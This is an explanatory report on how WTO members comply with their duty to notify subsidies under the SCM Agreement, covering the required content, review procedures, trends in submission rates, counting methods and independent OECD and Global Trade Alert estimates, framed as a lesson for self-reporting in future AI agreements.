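# How WTO members comply with their duty to report subsidies, and what the record implies for self-reporting in AI agreements

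## What WTO members must report about their subsidies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the rules under which most countries trade with one another. It succeeded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, in 1995, and governments also use it to negotiate trade agreements and settle trade disputes, as the WTO's *Annual Report* explains. Its rules require every member to tell the others regularly, in writing, what subsidies it gives its producers. Many do so late or not at all. At the end of April 2026, 100 members had yet to send the report due in 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

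The duty is a form of self-reporting, in which the state bound by a rule supplies the information used to judge whether it complies. An AI agreement under which states declared their computing power, or their support for training AI models, would also rely on self-reporting. Three decades of subsidy reports are therefore relevant to how such an agreement might work.

Governments usually subsidise for domestic reasons, such as keeping a remote coast inhabited or attracting an investor to a derelict plant that nobody will buy because of the cleanup cost. If a subsidy does harm, the harm often falls abroad. A foreign producer with lower costs can lose a sale because public money lowers the rival's price. A WTO training module for officials describes such a producer as competing with the subsidising country's treasury.

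WTO rules nevertheless leave most subsidies lawful. They prohibit only subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A member can act against other subsidies covered by the rules once they cause it certain kinds of harm. It can bring a case in the WTO's dispute settlement system or, if subsidised imports are injuring a domestic industry, investigate and then charge an extra import duty, known as a countervailing duty.

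A government can do neither about a subsidy it doesn't know about. Even to open a dispute, it must submit a statement of the available evidence that the subsidy exists and of what kind it is. Trade statistics may show lost sales or falling prices, but not a cheap loan from a provincial bank. This is why Jungsoo Hur, the Korean chair of the WTO's subsidies committee, called the reporting of subsidies the most fundamental transparency obligation in this field, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025).

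### Which subsidies count

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (SCM Agreement), in force since 1995, governs subsidies and the duty to report them. It defines a subsidy, which the original GATT rules did not, as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. The Agreement's rules, including the duty to report, apply only to subsidies that are specific, meaning limited to certain enterprises, industries or regions.

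A financial contribution can be a grant, a loan, an equity injection, a loan guarantee, or tax that the government would normally collect but chooses not to. The government can also make one by supplying goods or services, other than general infrastructure, or by buying goods. The Agreement also covers loans that a private bank makes at the government's direction, as well as income and price support. Nothing else counts, so some valuable favours fall outside the definition. The WTO's training module gives the hypothetical example of a country that exempts its makers of wagon wheels from the minimum wage and from limits on working hours. The exemption saves them money and no other industry gets it, but it is not a subsidy because it matches nothing on the list.

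A contribution confers a benefit if it gives the recipient better terms than the market would have. If a government borrows at 6 per cent and lends to a company at 8 per cent, when a commercial bank would have charged 10, the government makes money on the loan. The company still receives a benefit of two percentage points, so the loan is a subsidy. A government can also lose money without subsidising anybody, for example when it produces an input at high cost and sells it at the market price.

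Specificity separates targeted support from support open to the economy at large, on the theory that widely available support does not distort where resources go. Two examples from the same module show the line:

- The government offers wagon-wheel makers, and only them, a grant of $10,000 for every $500,000 they invest in energy-efficient plant. The grant is a specific subsidy and the government must report it, although it is perfectly lawful unless it harms another member's trade in one of the ways the Agreement lists.
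- The government offers a tax credit to any enterprise, in any industry, that invests at least $100,000 or creates at least ten jobs, and every enterprise that qualifies gets it automatically. The credit is not specific, and the government need not report it.

Real programmes are often harder to classify. A scheme open to all on paper can still be specific in fact if a few firms receive most of the money, or if officials use their discretion to favour them. But Article 2 requires allowance for how diversified the economy is and how long the scheme has been running. If a country has two main industries, the fact that they receive most of the support is only weak evidence that a scheme is specific. The government that runs the programme is the first to weigh these factors and decide whether the programme belongs in the report. A gap in a report may therefore reflect concealment or an honest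 view that the scheme was not specific, and readers cannot tell which from the report alone.

### What a notification must contain

Article 25 of the SCM Agreement sets out what a member must include in its formal report, called a notification. The duty to report is older than the WTO. Article XVI of the GATT already required governments to report any subsidy that increased exports or reduced imports, along with its extent, its estimated effect on trade and the circumstances that made it necessary. *Article XVI Subsidies*, a WTO guide to how governments had applied the provision, says a GATT panel found in 1961 that some governments were failing to do so.

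Article 25 notifications are due by 30 June each year. Members must report every specific subsidy granted or maintained in their territory, including agricultural subsidies and those granted by provinces and towns, but the duty covers only subsidies related to goods. Developing countries must report the same information just as often as other members, though the Agreement favours them in many other respects.

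For each subsidy the member must give:

- its form, such as a grant, a loan or a tax concession;
- the amount per unit of product or, where that is impossible, the total or the yearly budget;
- its purpose;
- how long it lasts;
- statistics from which others can assess its effects on trade.

A notification should contain enough information for other members to evaluate the programme's trade effects and understand how it operates. If a member leaves out any of these items, it must explain why in the notification itself. The Agreement does not define an adequate explanation.

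A member that believes it has nothing to report must say so in writing to the Secretariat, the WTO's permanent staff. This statement is called a nil notification, and others can question it. A member that sends nothing is in default, and this does not count as a statement that it has no subsidies.

Under Article 25.7, notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, its effects or its nature. According to the WTO's training module, nobody can use the notification as evidence, in a dispute or a countervailing-duty investigation, that the measure is a specific subsidy. The complainant still has to prove each element. The rule is meant to encourage governments to report doubtful cases, which they might otherwise leave out for fear of incriminating themselves. Governments do invoke it. India, for instance, cites Article 25.7 in one of its notifications and adds that it supplies the information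 for transparency only.

The protection in Article 25.7 is limited. A rival government cannot treat the filing as an admission, but its officials can still use it to learn that the programme exists and which law created it, and then look for their own evidence. Preventing this would defeat the purpose of reporting.

### The questionnaire and the two-year cycle

Members file on a standard form, G/SCM/6/Rev.1, which descends from a 1960 GATT questionnaire. At a meeting in late 2003, the chair of the subsidies committee told members that a revision was ready for them to adopt, according to the WTO's *Minutes of the Regular Meeting*. The programme of a WTO workshop in November 2026 still lists G/SCM/6/Rev.1 as the agreed format.

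The form has ten items, but the eighth is only a rule on layout. The entry below, from a notification that Chile filed in 2011, shows how a government fills in the form. It concerns a tax credit for investment in two provinces in Chile's far north. The WTO reproduces the notification as a sample in its training module.

| What the form asks | What Chile answered |
|---|---|
| 1. Title | Tax credit for investment in the provinces of Arica and Parinacota |
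| 2. Period covered | To July 2011 |
| 3. Purpose | To reverse the provinces' economic decline |
| 4. Background and legal authority | The provinces' remoteness; a law of 1995 and its amendments |
| 5. Form | Tax credit |
| 6. Who receives it, and how | Taxpayers who invest above a set sum; they deduct 30 or 40 per cent of the value of certain buildings, machinery and equipment |
| 7. Amount | About 1,000 million pesos (US$2.1 million) in forgone tax for 2011 |
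| 9. Duration | From 1995, open to new investment until the end of 2012; investors may recover the credit until 2034 |
| 10. Trade statistics | No data available |

An official in another capital could work out from most of this how the credit operates. The exception is the last line, because without figures on production or trade, nobody can tell from the notification whether the credit affects competitors abroad, which is one of the two purposes of notifications. The same filing covers a tax exemption in two free zones, for which Chile reported no official calculation of the revenue forgone and no assessment of the trade effects. Chile dated the document 25 July, more than three weeks after the deadline. A count of members that have notified would still include Chile, which is a reason to distinguish timeliness (whether a notification arrives by its deadline) from completeness (how much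 of the required information it contains).

The form itself allows answers with little detail. Each member judges what statistics to supply, and the form lists figures on production, consumption, imports and exports as only desirable. The item on recipients covers whether the money goes to producers, exporters or others, and through what mechanism, but not the names of companies or what each received.

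Members also do not follow the form closely. Mong and Xiang's *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database* describes how Secretariat staff tried to turn the 2021 notifications into a single spreadsheet. Norway skipped the title and began with the authority responsible, which belongs under the fourth item. Poland merged the duration of a programme with the period covered by the notification. China set out whole programmes as rows of a table. The staff matched questions to answers by hand, which became the most laborious part of the work. Mong and Xiang also warn against counting the spreadsheet's rows as separate programmes, because the years covered differ and a programme sometimes appears twice in one notification under a slightly different name. So even when a member reports fully, others cannot readily add up or compare its data.

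Members follow a different timetable from the one in the treaty. Article 25 sets a yearly deadline, and Article 26 provides for a "new and full" notification every third year, with updates in the years between. In the early 2000s members moved to a simpler practice in which each files a new and full notification every two years, and the others generally accept this as covering the updates as well. The rounds now fall in odd years, most recently 2021, 2023 and 2025. The practice rests on an understanding within the subsidies committee, and the treaty's wording has not changed. Members judge lateness against the two-year cycle, so the official figures measure compliance with a lighter duty than the one in the Agreement.

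### Review, questions and counter-notification

Members send their notifications to the Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Committee), which includes all WTO members and must meet at least twice a year. The Secretariat supports the committee's work and circulates the notifications, which are public unless the member concerned asks otherwise.

Article 26 requires the Committee to examine notifications, with special sessions for new and full ones. In practice, the examination consists largely of written questions from other governments and written replies. For example, the WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024) for a special meeting on 29 October 2024 lists questions from Japan and the United Kingdom about Australia's notification for 2023, the first on the agenda. The meeting date was about sixteen months after the filing date for that round. Article 26 does not provide for a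 verdict on whether a notification is complete or deficient, and the government whose notification is under discussion takes part as an ordinary member.

Members can also request information outside these sessions. Under Article 25.8, any member may at any time ask another in writing about the nature and extent of a subsidy, or why it considered that a particular measure did not need to be notified. This lets other members question judgements about specificity that a government otherwise makes alone. The government must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner", but there is no fixed deadline. A member dissatisfied with the reply can raise the matter in the Committee.

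If a member leaves a subsidy out of its notifications altogether, another member may report it through a counter-notification. Under Article 25.10, the reporting member must first raise the measure with the government responsible. If that government does not then notify it promptly, the reporting member may bring it before the Committee. The reporting member has to find the subsidy itself, from budgets, company accounts, the press or other sources. No member is obliged to look, and the Article does not specify what the Committee should do with a counter-notification. A later section covers how members have used these rights.

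### No auditor and no automatic penalty

Under these procedures, no one checks a notification against the notifying government's books. The SCM Agreement creates no auditor and gives the Secretariat no power to investigate whether a notification is true or complete. The Secretariat handles administration and educates officials. In 2026, for example, it ran a workshop in Geneva for officials from developing and least-developed countries who prepare their governments' notifications.

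The treaty gives the Secretariat a small independent role in a different rule, which requires some developing countries to phase out export subsidies on a product once their exports reach a certain share of world trade in it. Under Article 27.6, the country may report that it has reached the threshold, or the Secretariat may do the calculation at any member's request. The Secretariat has no similar role in subsidy notifications, although trade shares are far easier to compute from public data than subsidies are.

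Two other provisions come closer to a check. The Committee may seek information from any source it sees fit, but it must first inform the member with jurisdiction over that source. It may also ask a standing group of five independent experts for an opinion on the existence and nature of a subsidy. The experts drafted working procedures soon after they took office, but the Committee could not reach consensus on adopting them. When the WTO wrote its training module, which draws on filings from 2011, nobody had ever asked the group to perform any of its tasks.

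Outside the SCM Agreement, the Secretariat writes its own reports on members' trade policies. It covers the four largest traders every three years, the next sixteen every five years and everyone else every seven, according to WTO slides on its transparency mechanisms. Members can learn from these reports something a government left out of its notifications, but most countries are covered too rarely for the reports to serve as a regular check on the two-year notification cycle.

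A member that misses the notification deadline suffers no automatic penalty under the SCM Agreement. The Agreement does allow retaliation, but against members that keep a prohibited subsidy, or fail to deal with a harmful one, after losing a dispute over it. Article 30 applies the WTO's general dispute procedures to the whole Agreement, so a government could in principle bring a case over a missing notification alone. It would have to argue the case at its own expense, and could hope to win only the missing notification.

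## Official counts of missing and late notifications

The Secretariat counts notifications, though nobody audits them. It updates a compendium of submission rates twice a year, and the chair of the SCM Committee regularly announces the latest figures at the spring and autumn meetings. At the meeting on 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline for the 2025 round, the chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, said that 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's summary.

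Alisauskas also pointed to a long decline in filing. For the 1995 round, 77 per cent of members have filed, counting nil notifications, compared with 44 per cent for 2025. *Subsidies, Trade, and International Cooperation* (2022), by the IMF, the OECD, the World Bank and the WTO, reported a steeper fall, from 75 per cent in 1995 to 35 per cent in 2021.

Both comparisons are weak because members had much longer to send the older notifications. When Alisauskas spoke, they had had decades to send their 1995 notifications but only sixteen months to send those for 2025. The 2021 figure dates from 13 December 2021, less than six months after the deadline. A fair test of whether governments report less than they used to would compare rounds at the same length of time after their deadlines.

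### The counts by round

The table gives the date and result of each count. "Filed" covers both members that reported subsidies and members that sent nil notifications, because the chairs' announcements combine the two groups.

| Round | Date of count | Time since deadline | Filed | Not filed | Share filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1999 | About 4 years | 70 | 49 | 59% |
| 1995 | Autumn 2026 | 31 years | – | – | 77% |
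| 2011 | October 2016 | 5 years 4 months | 107 | 57 | 65% |
| 2013 | October 2016 | 3 years 4 months | 101 | 63 | 62% |
| 2015 | October 2016 | 1 year 4 months | 75 | 89 | 46% |
| 2015 | After March 2019 | At least 3 years 8 months | 104 | 60 | 63% |
| 2017 | After March 2019 | At least 1 year 8 months | 92 | 72 | 56% |
| 2021 | December 2021 | 5 months | 58 | 106 | 35% |
| 2025 | April 2026 | 10 months | 66 | 100 | 40% |
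| 2025 | October 2026 | 1 year 4 months | 73 | 93 | 44% |

The 2016 counts come from a statement by Jin-dong Kim, then the Committee's chair, which Williams (2016) reported for the trade publication *Steel Market Update*. Atieno, a journalist writing for *Science Africa*, reported the counts dated after March 2019. Chairs often announce only how many members have not notified, so the table subtracts that number from the WTO's total membership to get the number that have. It uses 164 members, the total between 2016 and 2024, for the rounds from 2011 to 2021, and the present total of 166 for 2025. Some members joined after the earlier deadlines and may not have had to notify for those rounds. Leaving them out would lower the 2011 rate by two or three percentage points and the later rates by less.

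Counting the members that actually described a subsidy requires excluding nil notifications. *WTO members' notification obligations over time* (Valencia, 2024), an interactive chart from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, separates members that sent nil notifications from those that sent nothing, and shows a clear rise since 1995 in the number that sent nothing. These data were also retrieved on a single date, 13 February 2024, so members had had much longer to submit notifications for the older rounds than for the recent ones.

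### Whether compliance has fallen

The counts of October 2016 and October 2026 are almost exactly comparable, because each came sixteen months after a deadline. In 2016, 46 per cent of members had filed for the latest round, and in 2026, 44 per cent had, a difference of about three members. The share of members filing within sixteen months hardly changed over the decade in which chairs complained most regularly about low rates.

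The evidence from the 1990s is thinner, but it doesn't show high compliance either. *A new template for notifying subsidies to the WTO* (Steenblik and Simón, 2007), a draft paper for the Global Subsidies Initiative research programme, gives early figures that appear to come from a 1999 Secretariat review. By then, 70 of 119 members (59 per cent) had filed notifications for 1995. The 2013 and 2015 rounds reached 62 and 63 per cent after a broadly similar time. The 1998 round drew only 35 notifications, when the WTO had more than 130 members.

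The share for 1995 has since risen from 59 to 77 per cent. Late filings probably account for some of the rise, but the Secretariat may also have changed which members it expects to file for that round, and the published percentages do not show how much each contributed. The 2011 round had reached only about 65 per cent after more than five years, so it is unclear whether recent rounds will ever reach 77 per cent.

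The notification rate may therefore have declined since 1995, but a fall from 77 to 44 per cent goes far beyond what the counts can support. According to Atieno, the Secretariat's background note of March 2019 put the share of members that had failed to notify at 25 per cent for 1995 and 48 per cent for 2017. The Secretariat added that membership had grown and the rate had fluctuated between those years. In 2007, Steenblik and Simón thought that the share of members filing was rising.

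Committee chairs have nevertheless described the problem in much the same way for ten years. In 2016 Kim called compliance discouragingly low. The chair who spoke in or after 2019 strongly urged members to file and to use the Secretariat's help. In April 2025 Wolfram Spelten of Germany expressed continued concern, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains a central focus at subsidies committee discussions* (2025). Bahamas Trade Info reported that six months later his successor, Jungsoo Hur, spoke of "chronically low submission rates". In 2026 Alisauskas expressed serious concern, and eight members agreed.

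Atieno reports that Dennis Shea, the US ambassador to the WTO, went further, calling the record abysmal and apparently getting worse. His evidence was that almost half of members had not filed for 2017. But members had had less time to file for 2017 than for earlier rounds, and the latest round nearly always looks the worst. Hur's word, "chronically", fits the figures better.

Alisauskas proposed to ask the governments concerned why their notifications were delayed and to offer them bilateral meetings. The chair also announced a webinar for early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare notifications. Under the present rules, a chair can do little more than persuade or help.

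### Late filers and members that never file

A member in the "not filed" column may be a few months late or never have sent a notification. Kim told the Committee in 2016 that many members had never notified, or had done so only in the distant past.

Of the 89 members that had not filed for the 2015 round by October 2016, 29 had filed by the later count and 60 had not. So roughly a third were late, and two thirds did not file for at least three years and eight months. Other rounds level off at similar numbers, with 63 members still missing for 2013 after more than three years and 57 for 2011 after more than five. Probably the same fifty or sixty members seldom or never file, but the announcements do not name the missing members, so they could be different governments each time.

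Hoda (2023), in *WTO Reform*, a working paper for the Indian research institute ICRIER, used the Secretariat's records up to the end of 2022 to identify which members fall short. The paper sorts members into the G20 economies, other important traders (those among the world's top 50 as both exporters and importers), least-developed countries and small island developing countries. Hoda found the G20's performance on subsidy notifications "splendid", with South Africa the one exception. Among the other important traders, the weaknesses Hoda identifies are in other duties, such as reporting import licences. Hoda concludes that the shortfall lies mainly with the least-developed countries, the islands and other developing countries with small administrations.

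WTO training slides from 2026 show a similar pattern for least-developed countries across all notifications on trade in goods. By the end of 2024, these countries had submitted 60.2 per cent of their one-time notifications, such as reports of their laws, but 39.9 per cent of their recurring ones, which include subsidy notifications.

Poverty alone does not determine whether a country reports. The Gambia, a least-developed country, had filed its notification for 2025 by the Committee's October 2026 meeting. But of the 33 developing and least-developed members the Secretariat had invited to receive practical help with drafting in November 2026, only nine had accepted by the October meeting. A later section discusses why governments do not report.

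Late filers include some large economies. At its October 2026 meeting, the Committee was taking up overdue notifications from India and Peru for earlier rounds. A WTO agenda from the years when members were reviewing their 2015 notifications shows that China had used a single document for several rounds, including 2011 and 2013. Such a member looks compliant in Hoda's percentages, which record whether a notification had arrived by the end of 2022 but not how late it was.

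Smaller members do the same, sometimes on a larger scale. The WTO's agenda for the October 2024 meeting lists one document from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that apparently covers rounds going back to 2005. One such filing can turn nine or ten missing entries into submitted ones, which improves the reporting rates for all those rounds. But a foreign producer who lost sales to a subsidised rival in 2005 learns of the subsidy nineteen years later, when it is too late to help.

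### How the method of counting changes the rate

The 2015 round has enough published figures for a worked example. The basic formula, as the WTO's training slides give it, is

submission rate = (notifications submitted ÷ notifications expected) × 100.

Both numbers depend on choices that the formula leaves open.

The filing rate depends on when the count is taken. In October 2016, sixteen months after the deadline, 89 of 164 members had not filed, so the rate was 46 per cent (75 of 164). At the count after March 2019, 60 had not filed, so the rate was 63 per cent (104 of 164). The rate rose by 17 percentage points although neither the rules nor members' obligations had changed.

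Judging by the early rounds, a count taken at the deadline would have been far lower. Only 12 of the 70 notifications for 1995 that Steenblik and Simón report arrived on time, so the rate at the deadline was 12 ÷ 119, or 10 per cent. For 1998, 3 of 35 arrived on time. For more recent rounds, the earliest count in the table is the 2021 count, at 35 per cent after five months. The first two years matter most in reading the rates, because the rates change fastest then and chairs quote them then. The 2025 rate rose from 40 to 44 per cent between April and October 2026.

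**The European Union.** The EU is a WTO member in its own right, and so is each of its member states. They file together. The EU's notification for 2015 is one document with a separate addendum for each state, and the addendum numbers on the Committee's agenda follow the states' alphabetical order, from Bulgaria at 3 to the Netherlands at 20. The EU had 28 member states at the time. If all of them had filed by October 2016, they and the EU itself supplied 29 of the 75 filers. One can also treat the whole group as a single filer, which removes 28 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

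| 2015 round | October 2016 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Every member counts separately | 75 of 164 (46%) | 104 of 164 (63%) |
| The EU and its states count as one | 47 of 136 (35%) | 76 of 136 (56%) |

Counting the EU once lowers the rate by 11 points at the earlier date and 7 at the later one. Both methods are valid. Counting EU member states separately shows how many members' subsidies others can read about, while counting the EU once shows how many separate governments or blocs carried out the duty. According to the training slides, this is the only point of method on which WTO committees differ, so rates from different committees may not be comparable. Britain's departure from the EU added another complication.

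The same adjustment makes the latest figure look much worse. If the EU and its present 27 states had all filed for 2025 by October 2026, they accounted for 28 of the 73 filers. That leaves 45 filers among the other 138 members, or 33 per cent. The EU's filing can also arrive in parts. At the October meeting, the Committee began reviewing the sections on Croatia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania, when it was already reviewing other EU material for the same round.

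EU membership also affects the long-term trend. The EU grew from 15 states in 1995 to 28 in 2013, and a state that joins becomes part of a bloc that files regularly. Enlargement may therefore have kept the overall rate up while compliance elsewhere fell. The published totals are not detailed enough to test this.

The ordinary rate gives a small Pacific island member the same weight as China. Another measure adds up the export shares of the members that have filed. Hoda gives no such figure, but a hypothetical example shows its likely size. The fifty largest exporters account for roughly nine tenths of world goods exports. If all of them except South Africa, which has about half a per cent, had filed for 2015 by 2019, and no other member had, the weighted rate would still be about 90 per cent, compared with the 63 per cent of members that had actually filed.

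The governments with the most money to spend on industry mostly do file, which is the strongest reason not to read a rate of 44 per cent as a sign that most of the world's subsidies go unreported. But a rate weighted by export share would be more erratic. When China was late, the weighted rate would have left out more than a tenth of world exports until a single filing restored them. Thirty small economies could stop filing and hardly change the result. Export shares are also a crude proxy for what other governments want to know, since a country can export a lot of oil while subsidising very little, or export little steel because the mills it subsidises sell at home.

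### What a count leaves out

A one-sentence nil notification adds as much to the submission rate as a filing that describes hundreds of programmes. A member may also add to a notification after it has been counted. The WTO agenda for a meeting that reviewed 2019 notifications lists a supplement from the United States to its filing for that round. It also lists one Albanian document that serves as the notification for 2017 and 2019, revises those for 2013 and 2015, and supplements the one for 2011. Albania had evidently already filed something for the three older rounds, so the new document may have made the record much better but would not have changed the submission rates for those rounds.

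A small island government with no subsidies to declare and a government with a large undeclared shipbuilding programme each count as one missing member if they send no notification.

Until now the Secretariat has concentrated on whether members file at all, partly because its databases lack the information needed to measure timeliness and completeness, according to the WTO's training slides. In November 2026 the Council for Trade in Goods, the body above the SCM Committee, agreed that the Secretariat will publish a yearly analysis of 92 notification requirements, with indicators of timeliness as well as submission rates, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). This should allow comparison of rounds at the same age without piecing the dates together from chairs' speeches. The decision does not cover completeness, which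 can be judged only by someone who knows from another source what the notification should have contained.

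## Notifications compared with independent estimates of subsidies

Several outside sources can be used to check, at least partly, whether notifications are complete. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, estimates subsidies from company accounts. Global Trade Alert, a private monitoring service, collects government announcements. The European Commission publishes the aid that EU states report to it under EU law. None of these sources measures exactly what Article 25 requires governments to report, so the difference between an independent total and a notified total cannot be taken as the amount a government left out.

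Notified totals are no easier to obtain. The spreadsheet that Mong and Xiang describe covers only the 2021 round (WTO, 2023). Anyone who wants a national total from it still has to read each programme's entry, choose a year and convert the currency.

### One loan, several defensible figures

Suppose a state-owned bank lends a steelmaker $1 billion for ten years at 2 per cent interest, when a commercial bank would have charged 5 per cent. The steelmaker pays $20 million a year in interest instead of $50 million, so the loan saves it about $30 million a year. In its next notification, the government might report the $1 billion loan, the $30 million annual saving or nothing.

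An official who reports $1 billion can point out that the SCM Agreement treats the loan itself as the financial contribution. The amount is in the loan contract, so nobody has to estimate what a commercial bank would have charged. But a reader who takes $1 billion to be the yearly benefit overstates that benefit by a factor of 33.

An official who enters $30 million reports what the steelmaker gains, which matters more to its foreign competitors. This figure depends on the assumed market interest rate, which the notifying government chooses. At 4 per cent the benefit would be $20 million, and at 7 per cent it would be $50 million.

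A government could also defend leaving the loan out. It might argue that the state-owned bank is not a "public body", because it makes its own commercial decisions. It might say that 2 per cent is the normal local rate for such a borrower, so the loan confers no benefit, or that the bank offers the same terms to firms in every industry, so the loan is not specific. Any of these arguments could be wrong in a particular case, but WTO members disagree about these points. The IMF, OECD, World Bank and WTO noted in a 2022 joint paper that disputes over public bodies and over the benefit from a loan arise more often in economies with extensive state intervention.

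Independent sources would not agree on the loan either. The OECD usually cannot see the rate on every loan, so it works with a company's total debt. According to its notes on method, it divides the year's interest payments by the company's average debt over that year and the previous one. It then subtracts the result from a benchmark rate and multiplies the difference by the debt. If the steelmaker had no other debt and the benchmark was 5 per cent, the OECD would estimate the subsidy at $30 million.

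Now suppose the steelmaker also has $1 billion of bonds on which it pays 6.5 per cent. It then pays $85 million in interest on $2 billion of debt, an average of 4.25 per cent. The gap narrows to 0.75 percentage points and the estimate falls to $15 million, although the state bank's loan is as cheap as before.

Global Trade Alert would record the loan as one entry. It generally excludes subsidies of $10 million or less, but for loans it applies this threshold to the amount lent. An $11 million loan on the same terms, worth $330,000 a year to the borrower, would therefore also count as one entry.

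Even specialists can blur the difference between the amount of a loan and the benefit to the borrower. The joint paper reports that 306 large manufacturers "borrowed more than $66 billion on below-market terms" between 2014 and 2018, which sounds like the amount of the loans. The figure is presumably the interest the firms saved, because that is what the OECD means by "below-market borrowings". The loans themselves would have been many times larger.

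### The OECD's studies of aluminium and semiconductors

The OECD began estimating industrial subsidies from company records because governments did not publish enough information about them. *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019), its study of the aluminium industry, covers 17 firms that together had more than half of the world's smelting capacity. It records the grants and tax concessions the firms received and estimates the value of their cheap electricity, raw materials and loans.

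They put total support for 2013–17 at between $20 billion and $70 billion. Nearly all of this range comes from the choice of benchmark interest rate:

| Support to the 17 firms, 2013–17 | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, tax concessions, cheap energy and other non-financial support | $12.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Cheap loans, if the benchmark reflects the risk of lending in dollars | $7.5 billion | $20.2 billion |
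| Added if it reflects the risk of lending in local currency | $32 billion | $52.2 billion |
| Added if it also removes the effect of government guarantees | $16 billion | $68.2 billion |

China's State Power Investment Corporation alone accounts for about $34 billion of the loan subsidies at the highest benchmark. Credit-rating agencies expected the Chinese government to rescue the company if it got into trouble, which lowered its borrowing costs. The OECD counts this as support, but an official filling in the WTO form might find no payment, programme or law to report.

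The OECD warns that these figures are not country totals, since they cover only a sample of firms. It also calls them lower bounds, because it lacked the data to value cheap land and water. For instance, the estimates leave out the rent-free government land that Bahrain's state-owned smelter uses.

Two cases from the study show how the kind of support affects how easily a government can notify it. In Québec, published decrees let certain smelters buy electricity from the provincial power company at one or two US cents per kilowatt-hour below the price other large users paid. The province's investment company also gave Alcoa and Rio Tinto 30-year interest-free loans on condition that they invested in their plants. An official could fill in the WTO form for both measures because each has legal documents and identifiable recipients.

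The privately owned China Hongqiao, the world's largest aluminium producer, received much of its support through a local state-owned company that sold it electricity and alumina, the raw material for smelting, below market prices. The OECD found that the policy behind such sales in China can be very hard to identify, and that there may not be one. Notifications are organised by programme, so they are poorly suited to reporting this kind of support. The OECD suggested that governments might also estimate gaps between actual and market prices, including for use at the WTO, though it acknowledged that the method has many limitations.

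In a second study that year, the OECD found that 21 large semiconductor firms received more than $50 billion of support between 2014 and 2018. According to the joint paper, they received about $7 billion a year in budgetary support, such as grants and tax concessions, and more than $800 million a year through cheap borrowing, which together come to about $39 billion over five years. Most of the remainder is presumably cheap equity, which governments provide when they invest in firms whose returns are consistently too low for private investors. Chinese firms received 86 per cent of the cheap equity, according to TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology.

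Cheap equity is even harder to value than a cheap loan. A loan has an interest rate, but for equity the OECD must estimate the return a private investor would have expected. In the aluminium study, one provincial company in China earned 0.7 per cent on its equity against a benchmark of 8.8 per cent. The OECD said that such a shortfall does not necessarily mean there was a subsidy, since private investors also put money into companies that then do badly.

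### The database of large manufacturers

The OECD has since extended the approach to a database called MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations). *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (OECD 2025) describes the first version, which covered 482 firms in 14 industries. In June 2026 the OECD (2026) released a public version that covers 525 firms in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. These firms received $108 billion in subsidies in 2024, or 1.3 per cent of their revenue, the highest share since the financial crisis of 2008–09. Over the whole period, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much relative to revenue as firms in OECD countries, depending on the region.

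OECD staff collect the figures by hand from companies' annual reports, financial statements, and share and bond prospectuses. They sometimes add government records, taking care not to count the same money twice. The estimates cover grants, corporate income tax concessions and below-market loans from any level of government. They do not yet cover equity provided on below-market terms, and they leave out energy, land and materials sold below market prices.

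A company's annual report shows the subsidies it received worldwide, while a notification covers only those given by one government. American chipmakers, for example, receive support in China and Southeast Asia, and European chemical firms receive it in the United States. The OECD therefore warns against assuming that all of a firm's subsidies came from the country where it is headquartered. This matters less for Chinese firms, which get nearly all their support at home. Even for them, however, the database covers only the largest manufacturers in selected industries, while notifications should include specific subsidies to goods producers of any size.

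Tax concessions are also hard to compare, because the database records what a company saved, whereas a government normally reports the revenue it gave up across all the taxpayers who used the concession. The database also omits a subsidy's purpose and eligibility rules, so readers cannot tell from it whether the subsidy was specific and therefore had to be notified.

In *Government Subsidies in Manufacturing Sectors* (2023), Hannes Jägerstedt of Sweden's National Board of Trade compared the main sources of subsidy data and preferred the OECD's, partly because companies face legal penalties for false accounts, while governments face no comparable penalty for a poor notification. Jägerstedt's main complaint was that the OECD's data were secret, so other researchers could not test them. The OECD has partly met this criticism with a public version that gives amounts by year, industry, type of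 subsidy and region. Outsiders can use it to study trends, but they would need details of individual subsidies to match them to notified programmes.

The OECD accepts that accounting standards differ between countries and that its sample leaves out smaller firms, but replies that governments' budget reports differ far more than company accounts do. It also describes its choice of benchmarks as conservative.

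Estimates for whole countries also exist, and seem easier to compare with notifications. Jägerstedt cites work by DiPippo and colleagues, who combined company and government sources and put China's support for manufacturing in 2019 at $407 billion and the United States' at $84 billion. But these sums use exchange rates adjusted for purchasing power, which make Chinese spending look larger than market rates would. Anyone comparing them with China's notification would first have to undo this adjustment, and would then face the same problems of definition as with the OECD's data.

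### Counting announcements

Global Trade Alert began after the 2008 financial crisis as a research project to track government intervention in trade. Its staff use software to search for new measures and check each one by hand before adding it. By 2023 it covered 126 countries, and official sources supplied more than 95 per cent of its entries. To be included, a measure must generally favour at least one domestic competitor over foreign firms, exceed $10 million and have the force of a decision, which a minister's promise does not. The New Industrial Policy Observatory draws on the same work and covers measures since the start of 2023.

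Jägerstedt counted the entries for China, the EU and the United States and found 7,606 grants, 4,161 state loans and 3,752 cases of trade finance (support for financing exports or imports). The number of measures is a poor guide to the amount spent. A government that publishes each of 200 grants separately may have 200 entries, while one that publishes only the programme funding its grants may have one, even if both spend the same.

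The OECD argued in its 2025 paper that counts of measures penalise the most transparent governments and give very large and very small programmes equal weight. It said that their coverage of China was largely limited to grants that listed companies had reported. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of countries. Studies that count measures suggest that advanced economies have introduced more industrial policies than China, while the OECD's own estimates show Chinese firms receiving far more money relative to revenue.

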